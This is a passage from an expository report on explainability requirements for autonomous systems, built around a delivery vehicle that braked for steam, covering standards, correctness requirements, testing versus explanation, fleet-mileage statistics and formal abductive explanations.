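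One worked example is a specification by nextVac, a fictional maker of household vacuum robots hoping to sell to hospitals and care homes. The company visits such places and sets its levels before it designs the product. Users get a manual and an interactive guide (levels 1 and 2), but no "why" function, because the robot has only a few behaviours and signals them with lights and sounds. Patients and visitors can also follow these signals, and physical cues show them where the sensors are (levels 1 and 2). Certifiers receive a simulation of the robot as well as the usual documents (level 3). The log records high-level decisions in a standard format (level 3), but not the reasons for them or any personal data. For lawyers, the company keeps complete audit trails of its quality management, risk assessment and ethical governance (level 4).

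This exercise is most useful because it requires nextVac to justify what it leaves out. nextVac omits the reasons for the robot's decisions because the robot does few things and does not learn, so an investigator who knows the design can probably infer why it turned left. That argument would fail for the delivery vehicle because its planner compares many options and depends on a trained network. The vehicle's specification should therefore require level 4 for investigators.

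A level mostly certifies that a facility exists. To award a robot level 3 for users, the assessor checks that it has a function that explains its last action. Winfield and colleagues say that false or deceptive information cannot comply, because the definition requires honesty. But they describe no test for telling honest answers from false ones, and no level in the table specifies a rate of true answers. If an assessor pressed the button after the stop at the junction and heard "I stopped for a pedestrian", she would find that the function works and have no reason to doubt the answer, even if it were false.

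The drafters debated whether to require explanations or only plain records, since an explanation adds the system's own interpretation and may introduce errors. They also noted evidence that explanations can make people too confident in a model. In 2021 they regarded the "why" function as beyond the state of the art in robotics. Language models have since made fluent answers easy to produce, which helps a robot reach that level even if its answers are no more accurate.

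### Requirements for explanations that are correct

Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, try to write correctness into the requirements. They first compare four earlier definitions of an explanation and merge three, those of Köhl, Chazette and Schwammberger. The merged definition keeps the audience and the context, and adds the explanation's goal. Under this definition, an explanation must contribute to understanding but need not produce it alone, because people usually need several exchanges before they understand.

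The merged definition also separates the system that explains from the system it explains. In one example, Bob tries several times to order coffee from a smart machine and gives up. He later learns from an app on his phone that the machine was still cleaning itself. The app is the explaining system and the machine is the explained one, and Bob gets the explanation at a different time and place from the event. By this definition, the delivery company could meet an explainability requirement with software in the control room, which is often easier to change than software in the vehicle.

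Leue and colleagues condense earlier lists of requirements into nine general ones, R1 to R9, under a single heading, R0. The right-hand column is an illustration that applies them to the delivery vehicle.

| Requirement | What it demands | For the delivery vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| R0 Explainability | The system must be explainable to a target group, in a context, with respect to a subject | Supervisors can learn why it stopped |
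| R1 Producibility | The explaining system must have the means to produce explanations | A program turns planner records into messages |
| R2 Understandability | The information must contribute to the group's understanding | A trained supervisor can use the message |
| R3 Presentation | The group must be able to take in the form | Large text beside the camera picture |
| R4 Content | The group must be able to interpret the meaning | "Camera only", not a sensor code |
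| R5 Correctness | The explanation must follow from provably correct models of the system and its context | The message follows from the planner's rules and a correct model of the street |
| R6 Goodness | The explanation must be correct and measurably aid understanding | Supervisors score better with the message than without it |
| R7 Timing | The explanation should be available before, during or after the event, as needed | An alert now, a full account at the debriefing |
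| R8 Scope | The explanation should cover one event or general behaviour, as needed | This stop, or all stops on cold mornings |
| R9 Modelability | Engineers should be able to model the recipient, the context, the system and the explanation | A description of what supervisors know and what streets contain |

Leue and colleagues include the two ambitious requirements, R5 and R6, in the definition because they think only correct information can support a goal such as trust. An explanation then has to be provably correct information that measurably contributes to understanding. Under this definition, a false account of the stop is not an explanation, and a machine that produced only false accounts would not be explainable, even if its messages were pleasant. The definition closes the gap in IEEE 7001, but someone still has to prove that the information is correct.

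They argue that such proof is possible because engineers build systems from models, so they can use those models to explain the systems completely. This is plausible for a coffee machine or a traffic light, whose behaviour follows from rules that somebody wrote, but much less plausible for a network that learned to recognise pedestrians from examples. No engineer wrote a rule for what counts as a pedestrian, so there is no design model from which to deduce why the network classified steam as one.

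Leue and colleagues consider provably correct models of a system achievable, but concede that a completely correct model of the context is a problem, because any model of the surroundings idealises them. In the example of the stop at the junction, the model of the street might contain pedestrians, vehicles and fixed objects but no steam. From this incomplete model and a correct model of the planner, the software could validly deduce "I stopped because a pedestrian was in my path", which is false. If it claimed only that "the camera software reported a pedestrian in my path", the statement would be true whatever was in the street. Engineers can therefore come much closer to R5 by requiring messages to state what the system registered and make no claims about the world, but the supervisor then has to judge whether the report was right.

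R5 and R9 are also in tension. Under R5, explanations *must* follow from correct models, but under R9 the relevant things only *should* be possible to model. If nobody can model the street well enough, the system may satisfy R9's weaker wording but not R5.

The evidence for the list is thin, as Leue and colleagues partly acknowledge. They did not search the literature systematically, and they checked the requirements against two invented road users at a junction with an intelligent traffic manager. One is an ambulance driver who asks for the quickest safe way through the junction and receives a route, with live pictures so that he can verify it. Leue and colleagues conclude that this case confirms the need for correctness, but a scenario they wrote themselves can only illustrate the requirement, not test it. The pictures are still a good idea, because they let the driver check the advice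 without having to trust a proof.

### Designing a system that can explain itself

One way to approach R5 is to leave the important decisions to a component whose reasoning engineers can inspect. Luckcuck and colleagues propose such an architecture for robots in places like nuclear plants. Its "Central Executive" has two parts. The first is a belief-desire-intention agent, a program that stores the information it treats as true, its long-term goals and the goals it is currently pursuing. It chooses among plans that engineers wrote in advance. The second part is an explainer that answers the operator's questions. All information from the sensors and other components passes through the Central Executive, except that components may communicate directly, to avoid a bottleneck, if they send it a copy.

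Their example is a wheeled rover that measures radiation among steel drums in a nuclear waste store. On its way from waypoint A to B, it detects an obstacle and goes to waypoint C instead. The sensor reading becomes a belief that there is an obstacle, the belief triggers a change of plan, and the explainer has access to each step. When the operator asks why the rover went to C, the explainer can answer that the sensors report an obstacle on the way to B and that the rover must not collide with obstacles. It could add a picture of the obstacle for the operator to check.

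The explainer could also answer questions about actions that the rover has not taken. An inspector might ask why the rover can't go to waypoint X, which is too close to a drum. The explainer gives the agent that instruction as a dry run and reports which rule blocks the plan. An inspector could test safety rules one by one this way, in simulation, before the rover goes near a drum. Because the agent reasons in logic, engineers can also use a model checker, a program that explores every possible run of the agent's code, to prove that its decisions respect a stated property.

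This design makes the explanation part of the decision process, because the explainer reports the belief on which the agent acted and doesn't have to guess at the reason afterwards. But it doesn't guarantee an explanation of how the agent formed that belief. Luckcuck and colleagues allow neural networks for narrower tasks such as classifying images, and the rover cannot explain in this way why its camera mistook a shadow for an obstacle. In the delivery vehicle, the Central Executive could truthfully report that it believed there was a pedestrian ahead, which is much better than "emergency stop", but nothing in the architecture would reveal that steam had caused the belief.

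The architecture was only a design when it was described. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026), a review of 105 studies, found that most approaches also remain conceptual, with few practical implementations. One of the more advanced is the MAB-EX loop (monitor, analyse, build, explain). The system monitors what happens, analyses the influences that mattered, builds an explanation from an internal model of causes and presents it to the user. Ideally, such a system would notice by itself that something needs explaining, whereas the rover's explainer waits for a question. The review also found no accepted standard for evaluating self-explaining systems, so a developer who built one would have no agreed way to show that it works.

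### Putting a number on an explanation's quality

R6 requires a measurement, and Bersani, Camilli and colleagues, in *A Conceptual Framework for Explainability Requirements in Software-Intensive Systems*, suggest a general form for it. They define four levels of explainability. At L1 a system ignores the need for explanations, and at L2 it recognises the need and collects data about the circumstances. At L3 it explains a single event, and at L4 it explains how changing circumstances affect its behaviour on average. At either of the two upper levels, the requirement is that the explanation's quality reach a threshold set by the people who will use it:

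Q ≥ ε

Here Q is a measure of quality for explanations from a given source, and ε is the threshold.

The choice of Q determines what the requirement tests. In one example, a hospital robot and a nurse compete for the same medical kit, and the software uses factors such as speed, position and battery charge to explain who is likely to get it first. For Q, the nurse could rate a sample of explanations from 1 to 5, with a required average of 4. Alternatively, the requirement could be that several programs give nearly the same explanation of the same event. Both measures are easy to compute, but they capture satisfaction and consistency rather than correctness. A nurse can give a 5 to a false explanation that sounds sensible, and several programs can make the same mistake.

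Another weakness of the proposed implementation is that it doesn't show what the robot's control software did. It trains a separate model to predict the outcome of the competition and explains that model's prediction with LIME, a method that fits a simple model around a single result. The nurse learns which factors influenced the prediction, which may help her decide whether to run for the kit.

International standards bodies have not settled on a measure of explainability. ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification, describes methods for explaining machine-learning models and AI systems and relates them to the aims of different stakeholders over a system's life. Standards bodies use technical specifications, which rank below full international standards, for subjects that are still developing. ISO/IEC TS 6254 can help an engineer choose a method, but a buyer who wants a pass mark has to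 set one in the contract.

### A requirement for the braking vehicle

A first draft of such a contract might read, "The vehicle shall give the supervisor a clear and timely explanation of emergency stops." Obaidi and colleagues derived ten properties of a well-written explainability requirement from earlier research, interviews and a survey of 20 practitioners. For example, a requirement should describe only one thing, use measurable terms, and name the actor, the trigger, the behaviour and the expected outcome. "Clear" and "timely" in the draft above are not measurable. One of the requirements that engineers in the study wrote with the help of a language model had the same faults. It called for explanations that would make a mathematics app easier to understand, but did not specify which parts of the app were difficult, when the explanations should appear or how to check them.

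Their list leaves out correctness, which the practitioners ranked very highly, because nobody can judge from the wording alone whether a requirement is correct. A precise requirement may still ask for something the supervisor does not need. The illustrative version below assumes that an engineer has asked the supervisors what they need, and its figures are invented.

| Clause | Text | Where the evidence comes from |
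|---|---|---|
| A. Time | When the software commands braking harder than 4 metres per second squared, a message shall appear on the supervisor's screen within two seconds | Logs of the vehicle and the control room |
| B. Content | The message shall give the label of the object that the planner recorded as its reason, the sensors that detected the object, and whether they still detect it | The same logs |
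| C. Comprehension | After seeing the message for five seconds, at least 90 per cent of trained supervisors shall state correctly whether the sensors agree about the object | A trial with supervisors |
| D. Cause | The detection that the message names shall have caused the braking | Reruns of the vehicle's software |

The company can check clause A for every stop in the fleet without asking anyone. It has to synchronise the clocks in the vehicle and the control room, and record when the message appeared on the screen rather than when the vehicle sent it, since a slow network could account for most of the two seconds. A short program can check clause B just as easily by comparing each message with the planner's record. A strict reader of Obaidi and colleagues would split this clause into three, so that a failure shows which part of the message was wrong.

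Testing clause C takes more people than one might expect. If 18 out of 20 supervisors answer correctly, the observed rate is 90 per cent, but at the usual 95 per cent confidence level the true rate could be as low as 68 per cent. To show with the same confidence that the true rate is above 90 per cent, the company would need at least 29 supervisors, all of whom answer correctly. The trial also has to include stops where the sensors disagree, like the one at the junction, where the camera reports a pedestrian and the radar and lidar report nothing. If the sensors agreed in every test case, a supervisor who always answered "yes" would get full marks without reading anything.

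A message can satisfy the first three clauses and still be false. For example, the planner's "reason" field might come from a routine that looks up the nearest detected object after braking has begun. If an internal fault triggers the stop while a pedestrian is standing on the pavement, the log and the message will both give "pedestrian" as the reason, and every supervisor will understand it. The comparison in clause B will find no error because both texts come from the same faulty routine. The European aviation regulator's objective that explanations be valid has the same problem, and it also lacks a method for checking validity.

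To check clause D, an engineer can rerun the stop with the pedestrian deleted from the planner's list of detected objects. If the vehicle no longer brakes, the pedestrian was necessary for the stop. If it still brakes, the message may be false, or there may have been two sufficient causes, such as a pedestrian and a cyclist who each required a stop. To tell which, she can keep the pedestrian and remove the other possible triggers. The requirement should also specify how the message must handle two causes.

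The engineer also has to decide how far back in the chain of events "caused" applies. In the original incident, the camera software's report of a pedestrian caused the braking, so the message "pedestrian, camera only" passes clause D. Steam caused that report, but no system could meet a clause that required the message to name the steam, because a system that could recognise the steam would not have braked for it. "Camera only" is probably the most useful part of the message for the supervisor. An investigator needs the earlier cause and has to look for it in the images and the network.

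An operator that buys its vehicles from another company can check clauses A to C with its own logs and staff. It must rely on the manufacturer, or on a laboratory to which the manufacturer has given the software, to check clause D. Anyone with that access could also test directly how often the vehicle brakes for steam.

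## The case for requiring verified behaviour instead

A certifier who can measure how often the delivery vehicle brakes for steam may see little reason to make it explain itself as well. The vehicle is safe in that respect if it drives past a thousand clouds of steam without stopping, whatever its messages contain. If it stops for one cloud in ten, a clear message on the supervisor's screen does not protect the driver behind. On this view, regulators should set a standard of performance, demand good evidence that the system meets it, and let developers use explanations where they find them helpful. A duty to explain can even cause deaths if it leads a manufacturer to choose a less accurate system because its workings are easier to describe.

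### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London made this argument about medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much of the breast as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials showed that this was false.

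London argues that a good trial can establish that a treatment works without establishing why, and that in medicine people know too little about causes for their theories to be more reliable than test results. He concludes that medical regulators should not put explainability before accuracy, since a less accurate program misses diseases that a better one would find. He proposes instead that regulators approve a program only for the task on which tests have shown it to be accurate. He also wants developers to find the limits outside which it fails and compare it with standard care in prospective trials, and somebody to keep checking its accuracy once doctors are using it.

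London contrasts medicine, where doctors prescribe drugs such as lithium without fully knowing why they work, with structural engineering, where engineers understand loads and materials well enough to justify a bridge from theory. An autonomous vehicle has parts of both kinds. The camera network is like lithium, because nobody has a theory of what makes a patch of pixels a pedestrian. But people wrote the planner's rules, so London's argument does not excuse a manufacturer that cannot explain why the planner ignored the car behind.

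*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) calls the choice between testing and explanation a false dichotomy. The paper accepts that explanation cannot replace a trial. But trials are slow and expensive, and they often enrol patients unlike those whom doctors later treat, so it helps if developers can discard a clinically implausible model before a trial begins. The paper also questions the comparison with drugs, citing X-ray machines, which only specialists may operate because users of a complex device have to know enough about it to control its failures. These arguments show that explanation is useful, but not quite that the law should require it, since a developer who wants to avoid a failed trial already has a motive to examine the model.

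### Decisions that need no explanation

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the need for an explanation depends on the harm a decision can do, not on who or what makes it. He demands a reason when his daughter hits her brother, but doesn't mind if she can't say why she suddenly starts dancing. Nobody would conclude from the first case that all children must be explicable. Similarly, a program that blocks a bank card after a suspicious payment needs no explanation, because the customer can confirm the payment and the bank only needs the program to be right more often than the alternatives. A general rule that AI must be explainable would forbid such programs or push developers towards weaker ones.

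Robbins's other argument concerns decisions that do need reasons, such as refusing a loan. An explanation helps a bank employee check the refusal only if she already knows which reasons are acceptable. But if the bank knows that, Robbins argues, it can write those reasons into a program as explicit rules and has no need for machine learning. He would therefore keep machine learning out of every decision that requires an explanation, which is a stricter position than most supporters of explainability take.

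This catch is weaker than it looks, because people can know that a reason is acceptable without being able to program it. Everyone agrees that a pedestrian in the road is a good reason to brake, but developers train networks to recognise pedestrians because they cannot write adequate rules for doing so. A lender may likewise know that debt and income are relevant without knowing how much weight each deserves. People can also recognise a bad reason without a complete list of good ones, as an applicant would if she learned that her postcode had counted against her.

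The test of harm is also hard to apply. Robbins exempts a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, which he reports it detects 30 seconds faster than human operators on average, with 93 per cent accuracy to their 73 per cent. He reasons that it cannot cause harm because operators would have missed the same cases without it, but admits in a footnote that they may come to assume there is no cardiac arrest when the program gives no alert. He also exempts a program that classifies moles, since a positive result leads only to a biopsy, but a false negative could leave a cancer untreated. His main point still holds, and the EU AI Act partly follows it by attaching duties to particular uses. The decision to make an emergency stop needs an explanation by his own test, because the stop can injure people.

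### The standard that people meet

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) questions whether humans can supply the reasons for their decisions that people often demand from machines. It cites a researcher's remark that human credit checkers decide largely in the first few seconds, according to how much they like the applicant. People also invent reasons after the event and mistake them for their real motives. Such reasons help others dispute a decision, but they do not describe what happened in the brain. Because nobody asks a judge for that description, Zerilli and colleagues see a double standard in proposals that require access to a network's internal workings. They criticise a House of Lords committee that in 2018 was willing to delay deep neural networks for some uses until developers could explain them fully.

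Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* rejects the argument, which it reduces to two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken. But Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation and object only to the form it might take. They want explanations like those people give one another, in terms of beliefs, goals and reasons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls these explanations from the "intentional stance".

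Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply with the example of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed in 2018, killing 189 people. In Dennett's terms, the aircraft's stability software "believed" that the aircraft was going up and "decided" to push the nose down. That explanation is correct but does nothing to prevent another crash. To prevent one, engineers needed to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor, which had malfunctioned. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people can change a program's design much more easily than a brain's wiring, so they are more responsible for what the program does, and it should normally meet a higher standard.

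The comparison with people supports testing in one respect. A driving examiner watches a learner for less than an hour and never asks how she recognises a pedestrian. But the examiner knows from a lifetime's experience of other people that someone who copes with a dozen junctions will probably cope with another that has steam drifting across it. Nobody has comparable experience of a network, which may handle a million junctions correctly and then brake unnecessarily for steam. Every vehicle with the same software also has the same fault. A short test therefore reveals much less about a network than about a person, though this is as good a reason for longer tests as for explanations.

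### False reassurance about single decisions

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) base their objection on the shortcomings of current methods. They describe ways in which explanation techniques fail when a doctor has to decide about one patient. Without suitable methods, they recommend rigorous validation, both on data like those used in development and on data from elsewhere, and caution against requiring explainability for models in clinical use.

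If a heat map over a medical scan highlights the kidney, the doctor tends to assume that the network recognised a kidney, when it may have responded to something else in the same pixels. In the control room, a heat map of the junction would highlight the steam, and a supervisor who half expects a pedestrian might see a figure in it. He could then trust a false label even though the map correctly marked the pixels the network used.

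Cinà and colleagues accept this danger but argue that it applies mainly to images, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. A doctor who learns that a patient's glucose level drove a prediction, by contrast, can judge whether that is sensible. The delivery vehicle's logs also contain meaningful values. A reader can understand "Camera reports a pedestrian, radar reports nothing" without guessing which parts of the image influenced the network. The objection is therefore strong against a rule that requires heat maps but weaker against one that requires messages like this. Better methods could also weaken it, although experiments have so far given reasons for caution.

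### Interpretable models in place of explanations

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, shares this distrust but does not oppose explainability requirements. As *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence in Marketing for Social Good* summarises her 2019 position, she takes explainable AI to mean a second model built afterwards to explain an opaque first one, and advocates inherently interpretable models instead. A simplified copy that agreed with the original in every case would make the original unnecessary, so a simplified copy of a truly complex model must sometimes be wrong. For high-stakes decisions, her proposal is stricter than most laws, because a company could not satisfy it by attaching an explanation program to a network that nobody understands.

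How much this would reduce accuracy depends on the task. Cinà and colleagues cite a stroke-prediction model that matched the most accurate machine-learning algorithm and was as easy to follow as the scoring methods doctors already used. Recognising pedestrians in camera images is much harder for interpretable models. The maker of the delivery vehicle could more realistically apply Rudin's principle to the planner and use a network only for the camera.

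London warns that interpretable models can mislead people too. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low risk, and the researchers preferred a less accurate model whose treatment of asthma they could inspect and adjust. London replies that the network's prediction was right, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care and so fewer of them died. Using the prediction to decide who needs intensive care would be a mistake, since nobody had validated it for that task. This is a fair defence, but a hospital can avoid that mistake only if somebody notices what the model has learned about asthma, and reading an interpretable model is a good way to notice.

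### Explanation as evidence in a safety case

Certifiers seldom have to choose between tests and explanations, because developers can use both as evidence in a safety case, their written argument that a system is acceptably safe for its intended use and surroundings. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020) quotes the Health Foundation, a British charity, as saying that writing the case also exposes developers' unstated assumptions, so that others can question them.

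McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, call explanation methods only "part of the answer" to the question of when to trust machine learning in critical systems. Such a method may show that a certain feature strongly influenced an output, but that does not justify relying on the feature. The feature has its weight because that weight produced accurate results in training, and the people who selected the training data and set the targets have to justify relying on it. For instance, they should be able to show that the data cover every sort of road junction in the country where the vehicle will drive.

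One such choice may explain why the vehicle braked for steam at the junction. McDermid and colleagues observe that the developer of an autonomous vehicle may accept many false positives, objects that the software wrongly labels as pedestrians, to miss fewer real pedestrians. A heat map cannot show whether that choice was reasonable, so the safety case should do so by giving the rate of needless stops, the tests behind that figure, and why the company considers it acceptable.

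Explanations can still improve the evidence. Suppose heat maps suggest that the network responds to pale upright shapes near the ground. The engineers can then test the vehicle with exhaust fumes, spray from lorries and plastic sheeting on a fence, although the heat maps themselves prove nothing about how it will behave. If the vehicle passes, the safety case will include results that nobody would otherwise have thought to obtain. If the heat maps were wrong, the engineers will have lost a few days of testing. The European aviation regulator gives explanations a similar supporting role in its rule that learning assurance comes before explainability.

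This is the best reply to Ghassemi and colleagues, because it does not depend on explanations being right every time. McDermid and colleagues warn that presenting an interpretation as more rigorous or complete than it is creates unjustified trust. But their reply also makes a large concession, because if explanation is one kind of evidence among several, a developer with enough evidence of other kinds could argue that it needs no explanations. The strength of that argument depends on how much testing and driving can establish.

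### How many miles would be enough

Measurement works well for a known hazard. If engineers drive the vehicle past 299 clouds of steam, chosen to represent the conditions it will meet, and it never stops, they can be 95 per cent confident that it stops for fewer than one in a hundred such clouds. They can run that test in a few days. The rate of deaths is much harder to measure because deaths are so rare.

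Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the American research organisation RAND, calculated in 2016 how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it is no more deadly than human drivers. Their figure for American roads was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose that a driverless fleet is exactly that dangerous, and that deaths occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is then e^(−rn). To rule out this supposition with 95 per cent confidence, the fleet must drive so far without a death that the chance falls to 5 per cent:

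e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = ln 20 ÷ r ≈ 3.00 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred vehicles driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover the required distance, roughly 275 million miles. Even then, many good fleets would fail because they would have at least one death along the way. The formula also gives the chance that a fleet of a given quality completes the distance without a death.

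| Fleet's true death rate | Expected deaths in 275 million miles | Chance of no deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 3.0 | 5% |
| Half | 1.5 | 22% |
| One fifth | 0.6 | 55% |
| One tenth | 0.3 | 74% |

A fleet that kills half as many people as human drivers would fail nearly four times out of five. After a single death, it would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same conclusion. The distances are manageable for more frequent events. At Kalra and Paddock's rates of 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, the same formula gives 3.9 million and 1.6 million miles. No real fleet drives that far without a crash, but the figures show how quickly useful evidence accumulates.

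### What driverless fleets have shown so far

Waymo had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025. Its researchers compared the first 56.7 million miles with human driving in the same areas and found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The company did this analysis itself, and the 85 per cent is only approximate because serious crashes are rare, but chance is unlikely to explain differences this large. For injuries, these results largely make the case for relying on measured behaviour. A regulator can conclude that this fleet hurts fewer people without knowing how its networks recognise people, although the result does not carry over to another company's delivery vehicle.

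The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the national rate, 127 million miles of human driving would produce about 1.4 deaths, and a fleet no safer than that would have a one-in-four chance of producing none. Waymo's total has grown since and has passed, or will pass, 275 million miles, but the death count also depends on which deaths are included. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and a person died. The Waymo was not to blame, but the national rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a strict comparison would count this one. The national rate also covers motorways, country roads and drunk drivers. If the right benchmark for a city taxi is half as high, the required distance doubles.

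### Why each software change reopens the question

The calculation of 275 million miles assumes that the same system drives every mile. Unlike aspirin, which stays the same after a trial, driverless fleets regularly receive new software. A company with 3,000 vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about five months to cover the distance. If it changes the software every month, no version reaches that total. To combine the miles of several versions, the company has to assume that each is at least as safe as the one before, which the mileage cannot prove.

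A software update can make an autonomous system much safer or much more dangerous. Uber's September 2018 software would have braked in time for the woman killed by a car running the March version. Suppose the delivery company retrains its camera network to ignore steam. Within weeks, the company records fewer needless stops. But the new network may also be slower to recognise a person walking through steam, and such encounters are so rare that the fleet might drive for years before anyone noticed.

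Engineers can rerun old recordings through the new software and simulate people in steam, which is much faster than waiting for them to appear on the road. They then need reason to believe that the simulated steam resembles real steam in the ways that affect the network's output, and that nothing else has changed. This is easier to argue when they have altered one written rule than when retraining has adjusted every weight, and formal proof can help with the rule. Information about what the network responds to is useful here even if it is never shown to a supervisor. The University of York's *How to achieve safe, trusted, and resilient autonomous systems* (2022) describes a similar change in safety assurance, from trying to specify and test every behaviour in advance to continually assessing evidence and risk.

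### What remains in dispute

London and McDermid both want evidence from the conditions in which people will use the system, and both expect someone to keep checking after release. Neither treats a post hoc explanation as a justification, and neither would approve a vehicle based on its explanations.

*Explanation and the Right to Explanation* recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, because the explanations people want are difficult or even impossible to extract from the systems. *"Just" accuracy?* (2022), however, argues that procedural fairness demands explainability when AI helps to allocate medical resources. The second position is more convincing where a decision concerns a known person. Even if the program that scored CK, the Austrian phone customer, had been right about 95 people in 100, she could not have known from that figure whether it was wrong about her.

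For the delivery vehicle, the dispute is mostly about evidence. Both camps would ask for the same tests in steam, but they would disagree about a vehicle that passed them all and had a good injury record, but whose maker could not say what its camera network responds to. On London's argument, a regulator could approve it for the streets and weather in which it had proved reliable. A safety engineer might still refuse to approve it until the maker gave a reason, other than the miles already driven, to expect that the next version would not miss a pedestrian.

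## What a correct explanation proves about a system

A vehicle maker asked why its next version will not fail to detect a pedestrian might point to explanations of how the current version has behaved. Suppose for now that these explanations are all true, and that each is a local explanation, meaning that it accounts for one output on one input. A certifier needs a statement about inputs the vehicle has not yet encountered. A verified property is such a statement: for every input in the operational design domain, if a certain condition holds, the system responds in a certain way. Local explanations do not add up to a verified property, as a very small example shows.

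### A braking rule with four inputs

Suppose a vehicle's software receives four yes/no inputs: the camera sees a pedestrian (c), the lidar sees an obstacle (l), the speed is high (s), and it is raining (r). The vehicle brakes if

(c and l) or (l and not r)

An engineer might choose this rule because raindrops can cause false lidar readings, so in the rain she wants the camera to confirm an obstacle. The regulator requires the vehicle to brake whenever l and s both hold. This requirement covers four cases, which differ in what the camera sees and in the weather.

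| Camera sees a pedestrian | Raining | Result | Correct explanation of the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Brakes | The camera saw a pedestrian and the lidar saw an obstacle |
| No | No | Brakes | The lidar saw an obstacle and it was not raining |
| Yes | Yes | Brakes | The camera saw a pedestrian and the lidar saw an obstacle |
| No | Yes | Does not brake | None, because there is no stop to explain |

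A certifier could check the three explanations against the logs and the source code and find no errors. The same vehicle could still, on a wet day, drive at high speed into an obstacle that the lidar had detected.

The words "it was not raining" would give a good engineer reason to investigate, but they do not establish that the vehicle is unsafe. If the rule were extended to (c and l) or (l and not r) or (l and s), the vehicle would meet the requirement, because the added clause is the requirement. All three explanations would still be true. The mention of dry weather would still be needed, since at low speed in the rain a lidar reading alone would not make the vehicle brake. A safe vehicle and an unsafe one can therefore give the same correct explanations of the same stops.

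The answer also depends on the operational design domain. If the company runs the original vehicle only in dry weather, r is always "no", so the rule reduces to braking whenever the lidar detects an obstacle. The vehicle then meets the requirement, even though the rule and the explanations have not changed.

Explanations are more informative about failures. If the vehicle hits something in the rain, a correct explanation is that it was raining and the camera saw no pedestrian. The collision alone disproves the property by counterexample, but the explanation also shows that the vehicle does not brake in those conditions at any speed, whatever the lidar detects. An engineer can use that information to repair the rule, but the case has to occur in a test or a crash before there is anything to explain. Leue and colleagues' requirement R5, that explanations follow from provably correct models,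 would guarantee that every explanation in the table is true, but it would not draw anyone's attention to the last row.

### A table that is safe but unexplained

A system can also have the required property when nobody can explain it. Replace the rule with a table that gives an output for each of the 16 combinations of inputs, with 1 for braking and 0 for not braking. List the combinations in the order c, l, s, r, from "no" to all four up to "yes" to all four, so that r changes fastest:

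0010 0111 0000 1011

Suppose an optimisation program produced these digits and nobody can explain them. The requirement concerns only the last two digits of the second group and the last two of the fourth, which cover the cases where the lidar detects an obstacle at high speed. All four are 1, so the vehicle brakes whenever it must. A certifier can confirm this in seconds without understanding the table.

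The third digit makes the vehicle brake at high speed on a dry road when neither sensor has detected anything. The requirement does not forbid needless stops, so the proof is valid even though the vehicle is a danger to anyone behind it. If an engineer asked why the vehicle had stopped, and the explanation was that neither sensor had detected anything, she would realise that the specification lacked a second requirement. She could then add it and check the table against it in the same way.

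Checking every row works only for small tables, because each extra yes/no input doubles the number of rows. With 60 inputs, there are more than a billion billion rows. Verification tools therefore check large sets of inputs at once, and some researchers use the same tools to produce explanations.

### Explanations that come with a proof

Alexey Ignatiev, João Marques-Silva and other computer scientists have developed formal explanations, also called abductive explanations, which are local but carry a guarantee. Let f be the system, x the actual input and D the set of inputs under consideration. A set S of input features explains the output if

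for every x′ in D that agrees with x on S, f(x′) = f(x)

In other words, as long as the features in S keep their present values, changing the others cannot change the output. The set of all features always satisfies this definition, so researchers look for a smaller one. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as minimal if removing any single feature would break the guarantee.

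*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to find a minimal explanation. The program starts with all the features and tries to drop each in turn, keeping it only if dropping it could change the output. In the stop where the camera sees a pedestrian, the lidar sees an obstacle, the speed is high and there is no rain, the program can drop the camera reading because the lidar reading and the lack of rain are enough. It then keeps the lidar reading, drops the speed and keeps the lack of rain, so the explanation is "obstacle and no rain". If the program tries the features in the opposite order, it drops the lack of rain and the speed and keeps the lidar and camera readings, so the explanation is "obstacle and pedestrian".

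Both explanations are correct and minimal, and the supervisor reads whichever one the order produced. In neural networks, the order also strongly affects the length of the explanation and the search time. Boumazouza and colleagues point out that choosing a good order is circular, because it requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation is meant to reveal.

Two true statements about the same stop can also lead to a false conclusion. The vehicle would have braked without the camera's detection, and it would have braked without the dry weather, so each was individually unnecessary. A reader might conclude that the lidar reading alone was enough, but the vehicle would not have braked if both had been absent. A program therefore has to prove that it can discard a set of features together, even if it has tested each one separately and found it unnecessary.

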